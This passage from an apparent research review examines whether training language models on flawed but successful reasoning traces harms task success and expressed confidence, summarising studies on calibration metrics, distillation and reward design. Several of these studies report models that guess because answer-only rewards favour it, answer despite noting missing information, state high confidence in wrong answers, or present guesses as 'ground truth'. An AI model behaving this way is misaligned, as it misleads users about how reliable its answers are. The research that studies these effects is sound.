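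A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 29.9% of test tasks when trained on all 97,000 steps in a set of successful runs, and 39.6% when trained on only the 46,000 good steps. This comparison avoids the main weakness of replacement designs, because both models trained on every good step. The other 51,000 steps lowered the score even though they came from successful runs and gave the model more training. In a repeat with a separate pool of 200,000 steps, masking all but the good steps raised the score from 27.0% to 38.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 33.4% to 45.4%.

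"Bad" here covers any step for which the grader, o4-mini, can identify a better one. For example, it marks down scrolling when the agent could report an answer already on the screen. When people checked 100 steps, they accepted 16 of the 53 that o4-mini had scored low. The flaws are mainly in the actions. The computer-use agent doesn't reveal its reasoning, so for the versions with thoughts, He and colleagues had another model write a justification for each action afterwards, including the bad ones.

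They also varied how strict the filter was while keeping the training set at 100,000 steps.

| Steps kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Scores above 2 | 29.7% |
| Above 4 | 40.2% |
| Above 5 | 43.3% |
| Above 6 | 41.3% |
| Above 8 | 42.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from excluding steps that scored 3 or 4, which the grader rated as worse than partly correct. A stricter cutoff made little difference, so the student seems to tolerate mediocre steps much better than wrong ones. He and colleagues don't report how many steps with each score were in each set, so a tolerable percentage can't be calculated from the table.

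## What training on reasoning traces does to expressed uncertainty

An agent that has learned bad steps completes fewer tasks, and ordinary benchmarks will show this. Flawed but successful traces might also teach a model to sound more confident than it should, which accuracy tests can't detect. There is little evidence on this second harm. Several studies measure how training on reasoning traces changes a model's expressed confidence, but almost none vary how much of the reasoning is flawed.

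### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

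Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers (three right), 60% on the other five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on the six right answers, 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Model A's confidence is 30 points too high on half its answers and matches its accuracy on the other half, so its calibration error is 0.15. Model B has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *CALIBER* and also report how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. This always happens with Model C, but no more often than chance with A and B.

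### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Calibration error and the Brier score compare confidence with the truth. Faithful calibration compares a model's wording with its own internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a trace like this:

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is how decisive the wording sounds, C is how confident the model is internally, both from 0 to 1, and F = 1 − |D − C|. Suppose a model solving the bakery problem writes "so there are clearly 30 rolls left" (D = 0.95), but its internal confidence is only 0.6. Then F = 1 − |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.65. If it had written "there are probably 30 left" (D = 0.65), F would be 0.95. F doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that is certain that 6 × 8 = 42, and says so without hedging, gets a perfect score.

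Gani and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash score the decisiveness of the wording, after checking its scores against human ratings. Internal confidence is harder to measure, so they used three estimators:

- DeepConf looks at how strongly the model favours particular next tokens.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines the token probabilities in a step with the confidence of earlier steps, using the model's internal activations to decide how much the steps depend on each other.
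- Sampling consistency has the model continue ten times from the same point and counts how often the new continuation agrees with the original step.

### Why flawed successes might teach overconfidence

In the reasoning trace "6 × 8 = 42; 42 − 12 = 30", the first equation is wrong and the second subtracts 12 rolls instead of 18. Neither step expresses any doubt, and the example counts as correct because its final answer is right. Fine-tuning a student model on this trace makes it more likely to make unjustified statements without hedging.

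An outcome filter may add to the problem by removing attempts in which doubt was warranted. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It sounds sure in 50 and gets 40 of them right, hedges in 40 and gets 10 right, and answers "I don't know" in the remaining 10. The filter keeps the 50 correct attempts. The share that hedge drops from 40% to 20%, and the "I don't know" answers all disappear because they never match the reference answer. The filter removes the most attempts on hard problems, where the surviving solutions are also most likely to be flawed.

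Reinforcement learning that checks only the answer creates a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that if a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, an unsure model does best by guessing. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Some behaviour of reasoning models fits this account. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the initial rate. Models notice in their reasoning that the rate is missing, then give an answer anyway. The paper attributes this to post-training that mostly rewards producing a final answer. It also reports that training on a single unlabelled example reduced how often the model overrode its own doubts nearly tenfold, while its internal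 detection of missing information stayed the same, so the models apparently could already recognise the problem but habitually answered anyway.

Earlier results are consistent with this. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models from early 2025 often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a finding that abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning fine-tuning, across 20 datasets and two pairs of models. Neither result distinguishes the effect of flawed reasoning from the effect of reasoning training in general.

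The opposite effect is also plausible. Long traces are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a student that imitates them might become more cautious. But it could also learn the phrases without the caution, as happened with the student that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on shuffled steps.

### More hesitant wording, same internal confidence

Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with versions fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, two million mathematics and science traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on AIME and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each cell shows the value before and after fine-tuning. "Match" is the average of F over the range of confidence the model actually uses.

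| Model and test | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | Confidence (DeepConf) | Match (RCC) | Match (DeepConf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.77 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

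The fine-tuned models sounded much more hesitant, but their internal confidence, as measured by RCC, barely changed. As measured by DeepConf, Llama's confidence rose and Qwen's fell, though much less than its decisiveness did. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution faithful to their internal confidence.

The wording became less sure, which is the opposite of the feared harm, and it might even have become more accurate. A different 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in the same study answered only 40% of SuperGPQA questions correctly, so a decisiveness of 0.5 could suit a model of this size better than 0.9. Gani and colleagues don't report accuracy for the matched models, so we can't tell.

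The internal estimates may also be unreliable. DeepConf and RCC both use token probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to "Wait" as its next word. A model that has learned to write hesitant text fluently could therefore score as confident on these measures even if it is uncertain about the mathematics. Sampling consistency is less affected by this problem, but the matched comparison doesn't include it.

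The three estimators of internal confidence disagree considerably where all are available. On AIME, the wording of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its internal confidence was 0.76 by RCC, 0.73 by sampling and 0.91 by DeepConf, so its wording was too decisive by the first two estimates and not decisive enough by the third. The estimators also ranked models differently. The student matched its wording to its confidence better than the larger QwQ-32B by RCC and DeepConf, but slightly worse by sampling. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

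The direction reversed when the same distilled student was compared with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. The student sounded more decisive but had lower DeepConf confidence. Its match on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.79, against 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. Imitating a reasoning model therefore has no fixed effect on how sure a student sounds. The student was also more decisive than its teacher, the full DeepSeek-R1, though less accurate, so it had not simply inherited the teacher's caution.

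### Better calibration with worse steps

Good calibration can hide bad reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical exam solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2 that reached the right option. When DeepSeek-V3.2 couldn't produce enough of these, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that answer, much as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. These hinted solutions made up 870 of the 20,356 training traces, or 4.3%.

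| | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, assessed the reasoning steps. Two clinical experts labelled a smaller sample and found that the share of wrong steps rose by about 13 points after fine-tuning. Even among questions that both versions of the model answered correctly, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In one example, both versions chose the right option, but the fine-tuned one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The overall rate of hedging did not reflect this increase in wrong steps.

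A model passes a calibration test if its confidence in its answers is justified, even when its reasons for them are wrong. Similarly, a model can pass an accuracy test even when its traces never derive its answers.

Jiang and colleagues also retrained the student without the hinted traces. On 500 questions, the average rise in step errors shrank from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so 4.3% of the traces accounted for about a quarter of the increase. However, the share of hinted traces alone doesn't predict the size of the increase. With a weaker teacher, 11% of the traces were hinted, yet step errors rose only to 41.1%. The strong teacher's own steps were wrong 17.3% of the time on the test questions, so the student was not just matching its teacher's error rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest it had learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get the details right.

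### Learning doubt from wrong answers

If outcome filters remove the examples that would teach doubt, putting some of them back should help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. Three off-the-shelf models, including Qwen3-8B, stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and were usually just as confident when wrong.

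They sampled 50 responses to each mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and replaced the confidence stated in each one with a target:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that were right) + ½ × (1 if this response was right, 0 if not)

If 20 of the 50 responses were right, each right response got a confidence target of 0.7 and each wrong one got 0.2. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses, varying which ones it learned reasoning from and which ones it learned confidence from. The results are averages over eight mathematics tests.

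| Reasoning and answers learned from | Confidence learned from | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.332 |
| Nothing | All responses | 43.6% | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Right responses | Right responses | 59.9% | 0.170 | 0.190 |
| All responses | All responses | 58.5% | 0.169 | 0.190 |
| Right responses | All responses | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.173 |

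Training confidence on wrong responses as well as right ones lowered the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.142, but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The calibration result supports the idea that removing wrong attempts also removes examples that teach a model when to be uncertain. But most of the improvement over the original model came from having sensible confidence targets at all. The formula also puts training on right responses alone at a disadvantage, because it always gives them targets above 0.5, so the student had no low-confidence examples to learn from.

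In this study, the comparison between the last two rows comes closest to varying the quality of reasoning. Both students learned confidence from every response, but one also learned to imitate the reasoning in the wrong ones. That student had the same accuracy but a higher calibration error, 0.169 against 0.142. This may be a sign that imitating bad reasoning can harm calibration without lowering accuracy. However, the bad reasoning ended in wrong answers, so an outcome filter would have removed it.

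The three students in the table that learned both reasoning and confidence were trained with a loss that weighted the confidence statement as heavily as the much longer reasoning. When every token counted equally, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the student that learned everything from all responses had a calibration error of 0.277. With equal weighting, a few tokens of honest confidence can easily have little effect on training compared with thousands of tokens of reasoning.

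The method also doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from sound reasoning. If 5 of 50 responses to a problem are right, each of the five gets a target of 0.55, whether it contains a proof or a guess. To teach a model to admit guessing, a developer would need a target that also depends on the reasoning.

### Rewarding answers or confidence

In the same study, reinforcement learning on answers alone did little to improve Qwen3-8B's calibration. Its calibration error fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of training produced worse calibration than every alternative tested.

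Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, added a reward based on the model's confidence during reasoning. They cut each trace at several points, made the model answer four times from each, and recorded how often it was right. A small network used the model's activations to estimate its confidence at the same points. The reward is the average confidence at points where at least half the answers were right, minus the average confidence at points where fewer than half were right.

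Suppose the model answers correctly 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the time at four successive points, with estimated confidence of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The extra reward is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. This is multiplied by 0.1 and added to the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Part due to overconfidence |
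|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.3% | 0.101 | 0.066 |
| Answer reward only | 62.1% | 0.130 | 0.065 |
| Answer and confidence reward | 61.8% | 0.091 | 0.036 |

On AIME 2025, answer-only training markedly reduced self-correcting language such as "wait" and "let me verify", while the model with the extra reward used it about as often as before. The two models were about equally accurate on that test (37% and 36%), so the drop probably wasn't just because the model had fewer mistakes to correct. But these counts are relative to the length of the text. Per response, the model with the extra reward hedged less and admitted ignorance less often than either of the others, so the phrase counts are weak evidence about honesty.

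Answer-only training raised the average calibration error from 0.101 to 0.130, but the part due to overconfidence stayed the same, so the figures don't show a general shift toward overconfidence. The model became more overconfident on the hard AIME problems and more underconfident on the easier MATH-500 problems.

Despite its name, the process reward measures only whether the model can already give the right answer, not whether any step is valid, so a memorised answer or a lucky shortcut raises the reward. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward does grade the reasoning, but they report its effects on accuracy and soundness, not on expressed uncertainty.

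A more direct approach is to reward the stated confidence itself. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave their model a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is its stated confidence. If its real chance of being right is *q*, its average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*. With a 30% chance of being right, the model gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

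Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the model expressed more than 70% confidence in 89% of its wrong answers, compared with 4% afterwards. Developers can therefore change expressed confidence a great deal without changing accuracy much. The same kind of training might repair overconfidence learned from filtered traces, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on flawed traces.

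### The nearest study of flawed but correct traces

The closest experiment comes from medicine. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model each patient's case and the correct diagnosis, and had it write the reasoning. The traces often revealed that the teacher had seen the diagnosis, with sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter student on the raw traces and another on traces for the same 18,388 cases with those sentences deleted. Every trace in both sets came with the correct diagnosis.

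| Average per response | Sentences kept | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.53 | 2.12 |
| Self-corrections | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Confident assertions | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Diagnoses correct | 17.2% | 19.6% |

The student trained on the improper sentences hedged more. Singh and colleagues suggest that the hedging came from disputing the supposed ground truth, as in "wait, the ground truth says X, but". The student presented a diagnosis as the ground truth in 34% of test cases, although it had not been given one, and that diagnosis was wrong in 89% of those cases. When it was wrong, the student's final diagnosis was correct only 3% of the time. A count of hedging words would make this student look more cautious, even though it regularly presented guesses as the ground truth.

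The comparison has only two conditions, with one training run each, and it doesn't test stated confidence against accuracy. The teacher also had the answer in view when it wrote the edited traces. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* found that students trained on such traces tend to state the answer early in their own reasoning, which shows when they commit to an answer but not how sure they are. Even on 387 problems that all the compared models solved, they stated it early 9.4 points more often than a student whose teacher had not seen the answers.

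The other studies vary something else, or measure something other than confidence.

| Study | What differed between the models | Did flawed but correct reasoning vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Gani and colleagues | Whether they had reasoning fine-tuning | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, main comparison | Whether they had reasoning fine-tuning | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, retrained student | Whether 4.3% of traces came from a teacher shown the answer | Partly, but the comparison is of step errors |
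| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Whether they learned from wrong answers, and which parts | No |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Whether the reward included confidence during reasoning | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Whether the reward included stated confidence | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether traces cited a hidden diagnosis | Yes, at two levels |

No published experiment appears to vary the share of flawed but successful traces in steps and measure the effect on stated confidence, abstention or admissions of guessing. The claim that outcome filtering makes models overconfident by letting flawed reasoning through is therefore still a hypothesis.

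It would not be especially difficult to test whether training on flawed but successful traces makes models overconfident. Researchers could use problems such as those in iGSM, where a program can identify invalid traces, and train models on datasets with different amounts of flawed traces. For each dataset, they could train a control model on only the valid traces. Each model would state its confidence with each answer, and some test problems would omit a necessary fact, such as the price of a phone call. Researchers could also train models on the same flawed traces with "I'm guessing here" added where the derivation breaks down. If those models stayed well calibrated while the ones trained on the unmarked traces became overconfident, the confident wording would be a more likely cause than the flawed steps themselves, and developers could mark the guesses in lucky solutions instead of discarding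 the solutions.
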